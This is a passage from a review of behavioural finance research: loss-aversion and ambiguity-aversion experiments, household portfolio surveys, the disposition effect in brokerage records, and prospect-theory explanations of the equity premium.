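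Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders in the four-hour group had an average of 36.4% of their money in the fund, compared with 27.4% in the other group. The article's headline figure of 33% more risk-taking comes from this gap. The gap appeared only towards the end, presumably because traders first had to learn that the fund tended to rise. Years of market experience did not significantly affect the gap.

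This result is roughly what loss aversion predicts. At the previous year's exchange rates, the fund would have gained 17% in a typical two-week period, with a standard deviation of 9%. If its returns were independent and normally distributed, its gain–loss ratio would be about 1.8 over four hours but barely above 1 over one second. Nobody watched constantly, so the contrast was less extreme in practice. The second-by-second group saw about 1,555 prices on average, and the four-hour group saw about 14.

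The figures for profit are less reliable. The average profit was 53% higher in the four-hour group, at about £616,000 of imaginary money against £402,000. But in both groups the average was higher than the profit of the trader at the 90th percentile, so a handful of people must have made very large gains. They probably made them in one exceptional week, which raised the fund's average return over the experiment to 236%. Still, the four-hour group did better at other points in the distribution. For instance, its trader at the 25th percentile made a profit, while the other group's lost money.

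Of the 342 people who registered, 35% never logged in. Larson and colleagues also excluded those who made no trade or were not professionals, which left 151 traders. If the slower display put some people off trading, those who remained might have been keener on risk from the start. The groups were almost the same size, at 73 and 78, which makes a large bias of this kind less likely.

Ambiguity could also have contributed to the result. The traders did not know the fund's odds, and those who saw more prices also saw more falls. A maxmin investor gives unclear bad news more weight than unclear good news, so she might have held less of the fund in the second-by-second group even if she were not loss averse. Gneezy and Potters told their students the exact odds, so ambiguity doesn't explain their result.

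### Where the effect weakens or disappears

In Gneezy and Potters's design, the students who saw fewer results also had fewer chances to change their bets. Charles Bellemare and colleagues separated these two factors in 2005 and found that less frequent information was enough to raise investment. Thomas Langer and Martin Weber also separated them in 2008, but found a strong effect from committing people to a decision for longer and a much weaker one from feedback. Larson and colleagues kept flexibility constant and still found an effect from information frequency, which supports Bellemare's finding.

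The experiments also differ in when the effect starts. John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian pointed out that subjects in most of the laboratory experiments invested less from the first round, before they had seen any losses. If loss aversion is the reason, they must have anticipated how they would feel. The professional traders, like the subjects in the 1997 experiment by Thaler and colleagues, changed their behaviour only gradually, so the same theory may be used to explain two different processes.

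In 2017, Beshears and his co-authors also reported the most serious failure to replicate. They had people from the general population invest in real mutual funds for a year. These people did not change how much they put into stocks when the researchers showed returns less often, combined the returns of several funds, or showed long-run instead of one-year histories. In the laboratory, the usual effect was not robust when the researchers changed the odds of the risky asset or made people wait several days for the outcome.

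Prospect theory implies that the effect depends on the odds. In an earlier article, from 2005, Langer and Weber showed that looking at results one at a time can make an investment more attractive if it usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss, as a risky loan does. So experimenters shouldn't expect less feedback to raise risk-taking for every asset. The waiting time is harder to dismiss, because real investors usually wait much longer than a few minutes for their returns. The year-long experiment is closer to retirement saving than either nine quick bets or two weeks of currency trading. Sending savers fewer statements might raise their stockholdings, but these experiments don't establish that it would.

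### Small stakes and stated rules

Even the subjects who looked like expected-utility investors were not following the theory as it applies to wealth. In the kinked model, the median Berkeley subject's aversion to risk was 0.057 per token, or 0.114 per dollar. For someone with $100,000, that implies a coefficient of relative risk aversion, A, of 11,400. Someone with that wealth and A = 30, which already seems absurdly cautious, would mind the risk of missing a $50 prize so little that she would put all her tokens into the cheaper of two equally likely accounts if their prices differed by 2%. Only 6.5% of the portfolios were all in one account, while 20% paid about the same whichever account the computer drew.

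The subjects must therefore have framed their winnings narrowly. The tests of expected utility allow this because they permit any utility function over the money in the experiment. An experiment with a $50 prize can't show whether people would be equally consistent when dividing up their life savings.

The rules also limited how much ambiguity people could face. The Berkeley subjects knew that the two unknown chances added up to two thirds, and they could remove the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of both accounts. An investor who doubts the equity premium has no second security that pays out exactly when her estimate is too high. She can avoid the ambiguity only by staying out of stocks, a choice the Berkeley subjects did not have. Someone willing to balance two accounts may not be willing to give up stocks.

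The losses were just as artificial. Gneezy and Potters's students could lose only money they had just received, and the currency traders earned credit for profits but owed nothing if they lost. People may bet more freely with such money than with their own savings, in which case the experiments understate loss aversion. They may also treat a paper loss in a two-week test as a matter of pride and react to it more strongly than to a dip in a pension fund they won't touch for thirty years.

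## Surveys that match measured attitudes to people's portfolios

Some researchers have asked ordinary households to choose between bets like those used in laboratory experiments. They use each person's choices to measure their attitude to ambiguity or small probabilities, then compare it with their portfolio. If ambiguity aversion keeps people out of the stock market, people who avoid bets with unknown odds should own less stock than otherwise similar people.

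### Finding the chance that makes someone indifferent

*Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2016) used the American Life Panel, whose members regularly answer internet surveys for the RAND Corporation. Of these members, 3,258 answered questions in spring 2012 about two boxes, each with 100 purple and orange balls. Box K held 50 of each colour, and Box U held an unknown mix. Drawing a purple ball won $15.

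If a respondent chooses Box K, the computer offers her the same choice with only 25 purple balls in Box K. If she now switches to Box U, the known chance of winning that she considers as good as Box U must be between 25% and 50%, and the next question uses a chance in between. Someone who starts with Box U next sees a Box K with 75 purple balls. The questions stop after four rounds, or earlier if she says she is indifferent.

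Her matching probability is the known chance that she finds as good as the unknown box. If it is 40%, her ambiguity aversion is 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points. A negative number means she seeks ambiguity. Her attitude to risk does not affect the answer, because both boxes offer a chance of the same $15. If she had to name a price for each bet, as Halevy's subjects did, her answers would also depend on how much she dislikes risk.

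Respondents knew that the computer would pick one of their choices at random and play it for money. Every bet was on purple, so they could not hedge by betting on a different colour each time, as people can in some Ellsberg experiments. But they might have suspected that Box U held few purple balls. In a later survey of 500 people, Dimmock and colleagues let half of them choose the winning colour. The average matching probability was 47.9% in that half and 45.9% in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

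In the main survey, 52% of people were ambiguity averse, 38% sought ambiguity and 10% were neutral. Aversion averaged only 1.8 points but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

### What ambiguity-averse Americans own

The table shows how each kind of holding changes when ambiguity aversion rises by one standard deviation. The estimates control for many other characteristics, including age, income, wealth, education, risk aversion and trust in other people.

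| Outcome | Who is included | Average | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns any stock | Everyone | 23% | −2.0 |
| Owns any stock | People with at least $500 in financial assets | 37.3% | −3.7 |
| Share of financial assets in stock | Stockholders | 51.4% | −4.0 |
| Owns foreign stock | Stockholders | 27.0% | −8.0 |
| Owns employer's stock | Employees | 5.0% | +1.4 |
| Share of stock in individual companies | Stockholders | 42.2% | −11.5 |
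| Sold stock in the financial crisis | People who owned stock beforehand | 7% | +4.5 |

Ownership is much lower here than in the Federal Reserve's survey because these figures leave out retirement accounts, where an employer or a default option often determines the investments.

Ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own stocks, as the maxmin model predicts. Dimmock and colleagues calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion lowers the chance of owning stock by as much as having $238,000 less wealth. But ambiguity aversion explains little of the nonparticipation puzzle. The ambiguity-averse half of the sample was 3.9 percentage points less likely to own stock than everyone else. If they had owned stock at the same rate, total ownership would have been about 25% instead of 23%.

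The results for foreign and employer stock better distinguish ambiguity aversion from ordinary risk aversion. Risk aversion should push people towards foreign stock and away from their employer's, while ambiguity aversion should do the opposite, and the survey fits the latter prediction. But only about 5% of the 664 employees owned their employer's stock, and the estimate for all employees is significant only at the 10% level. Among the 155 employees who owned any stock, the effect was larger (11.7 points) and clearer.

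In theory, ambiguity aversion can either reduce or increase diversification. An ambiguity-averse investor should hold a few familiar companies if she finds the market as a whole more ambiguous than those companies, and a broad fund if she doesn't. On average, ambiguity-averse stockholders put less into individual companies, so they were better diversified. But among those who rated their knowledge of the stock market as "very low", one standard deviation of ambiguity aversion went with 45.9 points more in individual companies. An effect that large is hard to believe from a sample of 319 investors, most of whom presumably rated their knowledge higher. When the researchers instead identified the less knowledgeable by their mistakes on a short financial test, the figure was 10.5 points. Both results fit the theory in direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

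The last row of the table covers sales between October 2008 and May 2009. Ambiguity-averse people sold more often, as maxmin predicts after a sharp rise in doubt about returns. But only about 37 of the 524 stockholders (7%) sold.

### Noise, financial literacy and reverse causation

Many people answered inconsistently. After estimating each person's matching probability, Dimmock and colleagues checked it with two more questions. The first set the known chance ten points above the matching probability, so the person should have chosen Box K. The second set it ten points below, so the person should have chosen Box U. On the first check 30.4% of people contradicted their earlier answers, and on the second 14.0% did. About 41% of the people in the main analysis failed at least one check.

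Random errors of this kind usually make a real link look weaker than it is. In other large surveys, repeated urn measures of ambiguity aversion correlated with each other at only 0.15 to 0.30. If the correlation in this survey were 0.25, the true effect of one standard deviation of ambiguity aversion would be about twice the measured one, or 4 percentage points of stock ownership instead of 2.

Leaving out the inconsistent respondents should therefore strengthen the results. On the main measure it did, and the effect grew from 2.0 points to 2.5. But in the simpler comparison between ambiguity-averse people and everyone else, the gap shrank from 3.9 points to 3.1 and was no longer statistically significant. Noise probably hides part of the effect, but it is hard to say how much.

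Poor financial knowledge doesn't seem to explain the link between ambiguity aversion and owning fewer stocks. People who struggle with probabilities might avoid both unknown boxes and stocks, but ambiguity-averse people were slightly more likely to have a college education and did slightly better on the financial test, which would tend to hide the link. People who failed the consistency checks also tended to be less ambiguity averse, which suggests that some of the apparent ambiguity seeking was carelessness. Financial literacy still mattered much more for stock ownership than ambiguity aversion did. A one standard deviation increase in literacy went with 6.8 points more stock ownership.

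Owning stocks could also change people's attitudes, by getting them used to not knowing the odds. The researchers asked about coloured balls instead of stocks partly for this reason, since owning a mutual fund is unlikely to change how someone feels about a box of balls. Reverse causation is somewhat harder to rule out for the crisis result, because people sold about three years before the researchers measured their ambiguity aversion. A bad experience in 2008 could have made some of them more wary of unknown odds in general, although Dimmock and colleagues think this unlikely.

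### Different results in the Netherlands and France

The LISS panel's *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice* describes an earlier Dutch survey with a similar design. In January 2010, 1,933 people completed three games of up to six rounds each, in which they chose between known and unknown chances. Half could win €15, and the other half knew their choices were hypothetical.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker analysed 666 of these people and found no significant link between ambiguity aversion and owning stocks, except among those who felt they knew little about future returns. This departs from the maxmin prediction but doesn't contradict the American survey, which estimated an effect of 2 points with a standard error of about 1 point from 2,943 people. With only 666 people, the standard error would be roughly 2 points, too large to detect an effect of that size.

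The exception for people who felt uninformed also makes sense, since ambiguity aversion should matter only to someone who thinks the odds are unclear. In the American survey, the effect on ownership was 4.6 points among people who rated their knowledge "very low" and 1.2 points among the rest. But this difference could be due to chance, so neither survey is strong evidence that knowledge changes the effect.

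Bianchi and Tallon (2014), in *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, surveyed clients of a large French insurance company and matched their answers with about eight years of the company's monthly records of their portfolios. The clients held *assurance vie* contracts, a popular product that lets savers divide their money between safer and riskier assets and change the split at any time.

The client survey gave only weak evidence that ambiguity-averse clients were less likely to hold any risky assets. Among clients who did hold some, the ambiguity-averse had a 7% higher share of risky assets, against an average share of 56%. In the American survey, by contrast, ambiguity-averse stockholders put less into stocks.

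Theory allows for either result. In the model Bianchi and Tallon use, higher returns come with higher risk, and ambiguity aversion can lead an investor to hold more. This reasonably explains the French result, but it makes the theory harder to test, because ambiguity aversion would be compatible with a positive, negative or zero effect on stockholders' portfolios.

The evidence better supports the model's prediction that holdings are slow to change. Ambiguity-averse clients were 7% less likely than others to have unusually large monthly changes in their share of risky assets. They were also about 2% less likely to move money towards whatever had recently done well, which clients did 43% of the time on average. A maxmin investor can ignore small pieces of news for years and still sell when her doubts suddenly grow, so these findings can be consistent with the selling by ambiguity-averse Americans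 in the crisis.

The cautious-sounding clients earned about 0.014 percentage points more a month than other clients, against an average return of 0.36%. They earned more than the others in good times and less in bad times, as one would expect from riskier portfolios.

The French data also have weaknesses. The bets were hypothetical, and the company's records don't include what clients held elsewhere. Bianchi and Tallon partly address the missing holdings by showing that their results also hold for clients who kept a large part of their wealth with the company. All the clients had already bought an investment product, so the sample is not well suited to explaining why many households have none.

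### Measuring ambiguity about real investments

Bets on balls drawn from a box of mixed colours can measure how someone feels about unknown odds, but not how unclear she thinks the odds on stocks are. Asking about stocks directly makes her answers harder to interpret. If she prefers a known 50% chance of $15 to a bet that pays $15 if the Dow Jones index rises, she may dislike ambiguity, or she may just expect the index to fall.

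In 2018 Baillon, Huang, Selim and Wakker published a method that avoids this problem. They divide the possible results into three events. For the Dutch AEX index over the next month, these could be a fall of at least 4%, a rise of at least 4%, and anything in between. The respondent gives a matching probability for a bet on each event and for a bet on each pair of events. Let S be the average for the three single events and P the average for the three pairs. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* gives the two indices as

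aversion = 1 − P − S

and

insensitivity = 3·[1/3 − (P − S)].

An expected-utility investor's matching probabilities equal her beliefs. Her beliefs about the three events add up to one, so S is 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so P is 2/3. Both indices are then zero, whether she expects a boom or a crash.

Suppose two investors with different probability estimates both follow Ellsberg's 1962 rule. Each considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible. She gives half the weight to her own estimate and splits the other half 30/70 between the best and worst cases. Her matching probability is then half her estimate plus 15 percentage points.

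| The bet wins if the index | Optimist's belief | Optimist's match | Pessimist's belief | Pessimist's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls at least 4% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| moves less than 4% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| rises at least 4% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| does not fall 4% | 80% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| moves at least 4% either way | 50% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| does not rise 4% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 55% |

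For both investors S is 31.7% and P is 48.3%, so both have an aversion index of 0.20 and an insensitivity index of 0.50, regardless of their beliefs.

The aversion index is 0.20 because the matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 80% instead of 100%. The insensitivity index is 0.50 because adding a second event to a bet raises its matching probability by an average of 17 points, when it should be 33. In this example, the insensitivity index is also the weight that an investor takes away from her estimate. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* therefore interprets it as the amount of ambiguity she perceives, from 0 if she fully trusts her estimate to 1 if she doesn't trust it at all.

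### Four investments in the Netherlands

In 2018, the researchers applied this method to 295 Dutch investors, with real prizes. They asked each person about the AEX, a world stock index, Bitcoin, and shares in a company the person knew. Only 55% could name such a company, and the others answered about Philips, the electronics maker. The averages below for perceived ambiguity exclude people whose index was not between 0 and 1.

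| Investment | Aversion | Perceived ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar company | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Home index | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| World index | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Bitcoin | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Aversion depended mostly on the person. Each person's levels of aversion were similar across investments, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.74, and a single factor explained 77% of the differences between people. Aversion was stronger among risk-averse people but had no clear link with financial literacy.

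Perceived ambiguity depended more on the investment. Its correlations across investments were lower, at 0.35 to 0.55, and people saw less ambiguity in the familiar company. Better educated and more financially literate investors perceived less ambiguity overall.

Among investors in the 2010 Dutch survey, average aversion to ambiguity about urns was 0.14, close to the figures for real investments. Their perceived ambiguity of urns was only 0.35, half as much as for investments. An urn therefore seems to be a fair test of how much people dislike ambiguity, but it greatly understates how much ambiguity they see in the stock market. This may be partly why urn choices are only weakly linked to portfolios.

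People were more likely to own an investment if they perceived less ambiguity about it. Ambiguity aversion had a weaker link with ownership, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for noise. But few of these investors owned the investments. About 30% held the familiar company, 2.4% (about seven people) held cryptocurrency, 1.4% (about four people) held a fund that tracked the world index, and nobody held a fund that tracked the AEX.

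The results for individual investments also changed between versions of the study. In the 2019 draft, *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, perceived ambiguity predicted who owned Bitcoin and the familiar share. In the final 2024 version, it predicted who owned Bitcoin and the world index, but not the familiar share. With so few owners, a handful of people could easily account for the difference.

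The researchers also questioned 230 people who owned no financial investments. These people were no more averse to ambiguity than the investors, but they were less sensitive to likelihoods. This suggests that people stay out of the market more because the odds seem unclear to them than because they especially dislike unclear odds. If so, teaching people about stocks might bring some of them in. But reverse causation is hardest to rule out here, because people also learn about investments by owning them. The researchers recommend a better test, an experiment that teaches some people about investing and not others.

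Inattention also affects the two indices differently. A respondent who switches at the middle row of every list of choices, without reading it, gets an insensitivity index of exactly 1. About a quarter of investors had an index above 1, meaning that on average they valued pairs of events less than single ones. Errors made up an estimated 25% of the variation in aversion and 47% of the variation in insensitivity. The figure for insensitivity would have been 75% if the researchers had kept the values outside the normal range. Some of what looks like perceived ambiguity is therefore probably carelessness.

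### Probability weighting and individual stocks

In summer 2017, Dimmock and colleagues surveyed 2,703 members of the same American panel to test whether people who overweight small chances hold less diversified portfolios.

Respondents answered six questions that compared a sure amount with a gamble that paid either $42 or $6. The chance of getting $42 was 5%, 12%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 88%. For the 5% gamble, which is worth $7.80 on average, the computer first offered $8 for certain. If the respondent chose the gamble, it offered $9 next, and if she chose the sure amount, it offered $7. After three rounds, it had a close estimate of the sure amount she considered as good as the gamble.

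If that amount was $8.25, she valued the gamble 5.8% above its average result. On average, people overvalued the 5% gamble by 7.1% and the 12% gamble by 2.3%, and undervalued the rest. Tversky and Kahneman found a stronger version of this pattern among students. Someone with their 1992 parameters would have wanted about $10.20 in place of the 5% gamble, while the average American wanted about $8.35. The survey's design may explain part of this gap, because the offers started near $8 and moved in small steps.

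Dimmock and colleagues gave each person a score by adding up how much she undervalued the three gambles with the highest chances of winning, then subtracting the same sum for the other three. A high score means she overvalues unlikely gains compared with likely ones. Ordinary risk aversion would lower her valuation of all six gambles, so the subtraction cancels most of it.

Among the 741 people who owned stocks outside retirement accounts, those who scored one standard deviation higher held 12.7 percentage points more of their stockholdings in individual companies, where the average share was 45%. The researchers also asked each person to name their five largest holdings and looked up the daily returns. People with high scores tended to own lottery-like stocks.

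Dimmock and colleagues also calculated the cost of poor diversification by comparing each investor's expected return per unit of risk with that of an index fund. On this basis, a score one standard deviation higher cost the average stockholder $2,504 a year and the median stockholder $351. The average is much higher because a small number of large portfolios account for much of the cost. The calculation assumes that people put equal amounts into each company and that their funds track the market.

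Probability weighting didn't predict whether people owned stocks. People who scored high on it were more likely to own shares in individual companies and more likely to own nothing, so the two effects offset each other. They were less likely to hold only mutual funds, the choice standard theory recommends. This fits prospect theory fairly well, since a diversified fund offers little chance of a huge gain and some chance of a crash.

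Other traits don't easily explain these results. General optimism would make people value likely gains more as well as unlikely ones, and people with high scores were not noticeably less numerate or financially literate. The questions state the odds, so the scores can't reflect mistaken beliefs about particular companies. Oprea's argument about complexity still applies. Someone who finds gambles confusing may give middling answers to all six questions, which would raise her score, and may also find it easier to buy shares in a company she has heard of than to compare funds. The same four researchers produced both American studies with the same panel, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

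### Loss aversion among private investors

Boram Lee and Yulia Veld-Merkoulova tested the other main part of prospect theory in *Myopic loss aversion and stock investments* (2016). Using survey data on private investors, they found that those with more myopic loss aversion put a smaller share of their assets into stocks, as Benartzi and Thaler's theory predicts. Their data cover people's own savings rather than the small sums in Gneezy and Potters's experiment.

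In a survey, though, people decide for themselves how often to look at their returns. An investor with most of her savings in stocks has more reason to check them, so frequent checkers would tend to hold more stocks, which would hide some of the effect. Other influences could exaggerate it. Experienced investors tend to be less loss averse, according to Mrkva and colleagues, and may also hold more stocks because they know more about them.

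The survey therefore gives some reason to think that loss-averse people who watch their investments closely hold fewer stocks, but not that they would buy more if they looked less often. The year-long experiment by Beshears and his co-authors is better evidence on whether looking less often matters, because the researchers decided how often people saw their returns. They found no effect.

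## What trading records and market prices show

A broker's records show what people did with their own savings, often over many years, but not why they did it. Motives are even harder to infer from prices, because each price combines the decisions of many investors. Economists have used both kinds of data mainly to test prospect theory, starting with the disposition effect.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

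Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the disposition effect in 1985, and Terrance Odean published the standard test of it in 1998. Odean had the records of 10,000 accounts at a large US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. Barber and Odean explain in *The Courage of Misguided Convictions* that just counting sales would have been misleading, because most holdings are winners in a rising market, so even someone who sold at random would sell more winners than losers.

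Odean therefore looked at every day on which an investor sold something, and compared what she sold with what she could have sold. A stock that she sold for more than its average purchase price was a realised gain, and a stock that she kept while it stood above that price was a paper gain. Losses worked the same way. The two selling rates are

PGR = realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains)

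and

PLR = realised losses / (realised losses + paper losses).

If an investor holds four winners and five losers and sells one of each, her PGR is 25% and her PLR is 20%. Over all accounts, the rates were:

| | Whole year | January to November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains realised (PGR) | 14.8% | 15.2% | 10.8% |
| Losses realised (PLR) | 9.8% | 9.4% | 12.8% |

Investors were about 50% more likely to sell a winner, a stock that had risen since they bought it, than a loser, one that had fallen. Taxes should have produced the opposite pattern, since US investors pay tax on the gains they realise and can deduct their losses. Taxes do seem to explain why December was an exception, because it is the last chance to use a loss in that year's tax return. When Barber and Odean repeated the test on 78,000 households from 1991 to 1996, the rates of sale were 14.4% for winners and 8.6% for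 losers.

Investors might also sell a winner because it has grown to take up too much of their portfolio, but the effect remained when Odean left out sales by anyone who bought another stock within three weeks. Or they might expect their losers to recover, but on average the winners they sold beat the losers they kept by 3.4 percentage points over the next year. That rules out good private information as the explanation, though investors could still have mistakenly believed that their losers would recover.

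### Does prospect theory predict it?

Prospect theory seemed to explain the disposition effect easily. Suppose an investor measures gains and losses from the price she paid. When her stock is up, she is on the part of the value function where people avoid risk, so she sells. When it is down, she is on the part where they seek risk, so she keeps it.

Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, modeled this argument and found that it often fails. Their investor can trade a stock during the year and gets utility at the end of the year from her total gain or loss on it. She has the 1992 value function but weights outcomes by their actual probabilities.

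In one example, a $40 share has an equal chance of rising by about 25% or falling by about 15% in each half of the year. The investor's best plan is to buy four shares, partly with borrowed money. If the price rises, she is $40 ahead and increases her holding to 5.05 shares. If it falls, she is $24 behind and cuts back to 3.06 shares. She buys after a gain and sells after a loss, which is the reverse of the disposition effect.

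She does this because the 1992 value function bends sharply at zero but is almost straight everywhere else. Once she is $40 ahead, she hardly minds risk as long as she can't end the year with a loss, so she buys as much as that limit allows. A fall in the second half of the year would still leave her $1.60 ahead. When she is $24 behind, she wants a chance to get back to zero, but a dollar gained beyond that point is worth much less to her than a dollar of loss recovered, so she buys only the smaller holding needed to win back $24. The $40 gain is larger than the $24 loss because a loss-averse investor would not have bought a stock with less favourable odds.

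Barberis and Xiong then simulated 10,000 such investors, each with four stocks, and applied Odean's method to their trades. Each cell below gives the PGR followed by the PLR.

| Stock's expected return | 2 trading periods a year | 4 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy | 55%, 51% |
| 6% | Doesn't buy | 70%, 25% | 58%, 47% |
| 10% | 0%, 100% | 43%, 70% | 36%, 69% |
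| 13% | 0%, 100% | 28%, 77% | 25%, 78% |

Across all the simulations, investors bought the stock in 33 combinations of expected return and trading frequency, but showed the disposition effect in only 11 of them. Those 11 tend to combine modest expected returns with frequent trading, conditions that Barberis and Xiong accept some readers will find the most realistic. So prospect theory is compatible with the disposition effect but doesn't imply it.

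### Enjoying the sale itself

Barberis and Xiong found that prospect theory predicts the disposition effect more reliably, though still not always, if people feel a gain or loss when they sell rather than at the end of the year. The curvature of the value function then rewards taking gains in pieces. Two separate gains of $20 have a total value of 27.9 on the 1992 curve, while a single gain of $40 has a value of 25.7. For losses, it is better to wait and take them all at once.

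Barberis and Xiong (2008) developed the idea into a theory in *Realization Utility*. They suggest that people remember their investing as a series of episodes, such as buying IBM at $80 and selling it at $100. Selling completes an episode, so the sale itself brings pleasure if it was at a gain and pain if it was at a loss. They expect this to matter more for single stocks and houses than for funds, whose purchase prices people remember less well.

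In this theory, impatience alone can produce the disposition effect, without loss aversion or a curved value function. Suppose an investor discounts future feelings by 8% a year. A $1,000 gain she realizes today counts in full, while a $1,000 loss she puts off for five years counts as only $681 today. In the model, she chooses to sell only when the price is far enough above what she paid, and she sells losers only when she suddenly needs cash.

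The same impatience can make her prefer volatile stocks, because she can soon enjoy a large gain but postpone a large loss. It would also lead to a burst of selling when a stock passes its previous high. If that high was $45, investors waiting for $45 or less have already sold, and those waiting for more begin to sell only when the stock rises above $45. Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju had found such an effect among Finnish investors.

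An experiment that Martin Weber and Colin Camerer published in 1998 supports the idea that the act of selling matters. When the experimenters automatically sold everyone's shares after each period and let people buy them back without a fee, the disposition effect was much weaker. Someone who held a losing stock because she expected it to recover should have bought it back.

### A V-shaped selling pattern

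If people dislike realising any loss, they should be more willing to sell a stock that is slightly above its purchase price than one that is slightly below it. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, looked for this jump in the records of 77,037 accounts at a discount broker from 1990 to 1996. Taxes and beliefs should be nearly the same on either side of the purchase price, so they are unlikely to explain a jump there.

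They found almost no jump. One method gave estimates of up to 6.4% of the average chance of a sale, none of them statistically significant. Another gave significant estimates of 4.1% to 5.7% when they pooled all holding periods. For stocks held up to a year, the jump could account for at most 3.8% of the disposition effect.

Investors were least likely to sell a stock when its price was near what they had paid, and more likely to sell the further it had moved in either direction. One day after buying, they sold 1.57% of stocks that had moved by 5% or less and 3.03% of those that had moved further. The chance of a sale rose more steeply with gains than with losses, which is why investors sold winners more often on average.

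Ben-David and Hirshleifer suggest that beliefs could explain the V. People who trade on their own opinions have little reason to reconsider when the price has barely moved. After a large move, they may decide that the price now reflects their opinion or that they were wrong. The V was steeper among men and frequent traders, two groups that earlier research had linked to overconfidence. After large moves, investors also bought more shares of stocks they already held, and they did so more often after losses than after gains. Buying shares doesn't realise a gain or loss, so a dislike of realising losses can't directly explain that difference.

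These results are strong evidence against a simple aversion to selling below the purchase price, but weaker evidence against realisation utility. In Barberis and Xiong's model, nobody sells voluntarily for a tiny gain, so selling need not jump at zero. The model also predicts that selling rises with the size of a gain but doesn't depend on the size of a loss. This roughly matches the records for stocks held longer than ten days. The prediction fails for stocks held for less time, because investors sold large losers more often than small ones.

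In newer versions of realisation utility, investors can choose to sell losers. Ingersoll and Jin (2014), in *Realization Utility with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, combined the theory with prospect theory's S-shaped value function. Selling a big loser then lets the investor start again from a new purchase price, where gains feel larger. Their model can match Odean's two selling rates. CKGSB's *Why Investors Hold Losing Stocks* (2026) describes a model by Min Dai, Cong Qin and Neng Wang in which investors with enough savings sell even at a deep loss, while those who borrow to invest hold on longer. Once the theory permits almost any pattern of selling losers, the pattern alone is only weak evidence for it.

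### Preferences or beliefs about the stock?

*Irrational Beliefs May Drive the Disposition Effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 237 financial professionals. Each person held an asset worth €16 that would rise or fall by €8 in each of two periods. A good asset had a 75% chance of rising each time and a bad one had a 25% chance, but participants didn't know which kind they had.

If the two kinds of asset were equally likely at the start, a first rise makes it 75% likely that the asset is good. The chance of a second rise is then 62.5%, and the asset is worth €26 on average. After a first fall, it is worth €6 on average. But someone who learns nothing from the first period still sees an even chance of a rise, so she values the asset at €24 after a gain and €8 after a loss. If she is offered €26 for the winner and €6 for the loser, she sells the winner and keeps the loser, even if she has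 no feelings about gains and losses.

Of the professionals, 34% made that pair of choices, though people answering at random would make it a quarter of the time. Of the professionals who made it, only 19% avoided risk after a gain and sought it after a loss, as prospect theory would require. Ellsberg's kind of uncertainty could also produce the effect, since people often avoid ambiguity about gains and seek it about losses. But only 7% of the same group showed a matching pattern in their attitudes to not knowing the asset's type. Most of the effect seemed to come from learning too little from the first price change.

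Other recent studies suggest that an investor's disposition effect can change. Yeung and colleagues (2025), as described by The Evidence-Based Investor, followed 189,530 Chinese investors through the boom and crash of 2013 to 2016. Past losses strengthened an investor's disposition effect by about 10%, and past gains weakened it by about as much. A fixed value function does not by itself predict these changes.

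How investors treat a holding also depends on the rest of their portfolio, so they frame holdings less narrowly than the simplest models assume. Mazzucchelli, Zanotti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Short Exposure and Systematic Risk Exposure Drive Asymmetries*, studied about 700,000 trades by Italian private investors in eight funds that bet either on or against the same share index. When each holding was judged separately, the disposition effect was weaker for funds that bet against the index, but in portfolios that were in profit overall, it was stronger for those funds.

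Odean's measure also has a mechanical problem. Many investors place orders to sell if the price rises to a set level. These orders go through only after a rise, which raises the share of gains realised. In *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) tested this in the laboratory and concluded that such orders can bias the usual measures but the measures remain informative.

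Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found some support for the idea that people judge their investing by the results of what they have sold. Customers of a Dutch bank who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their investing ability. Participants in experiments who did the same were also overconfident, and they went on to take more risk. Selling winners may therefore change what people believe about themselves, even if beliefs about the stock caused the sale.

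### Stocks, bonds and a yearly review

Prospect theory's best-known application to prices is Benartzi and Thaler's explanation of the equity premium, which they circulated in 1993 and published in 1995. They kept the 1992 preferences fixed and asked how often people would have to evaluate their returns to find stocks and bonds equally attractive.

Benartzi and Thaler drew 10,000 returns at random from the US record for 1926 to 1990, for periods of one to 18 months. They scored each set of returns with prospect theory's 1992 value function and probability weights. Stocks scored worse than bonds over short periods and better over long ones. When returns were not adjusted for inflation, stocks and five-year bonds scored the same at 11 to 12 months. An investor who reviewed her returns once a year would get the highest score with about half her money in stocks.

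A year is a plausible period, because people file taxes and receive their fullest account statements once a year. The half-and-half split was also the most common choice in the main US retirement plan for university staff, and it was not far from the 60% or so that company pension funds often held in stocks.

Loss aversion does most of the work. Without probability weighting the period falls to 10 months, and with a straight value function as well it falls to eight. Benartzi and Thaler also calculated the premium over bonds that investors would demand if they evaluated their returns less often:

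| Evaluation period | Premium after inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5 points |
| 2 years | 4.65 points |
| 5 years | 3.0 points |
| 10 years | 2.0 points |
| 20 years | 1.4 points |

The match is weak evidence because nobody had measured the evaluation period, and Benartzi and Thaler chose the one that fitted the premium. A theory with one adjustable number can nearly always match one fact. The only real test is whether the chosen period looks reasonable, and a wide range of periods would. If stocks had beaten bonds by only 3 points, the same method would have given a period of five years, which one could also have defended because many people revisit long-term plans every few years.

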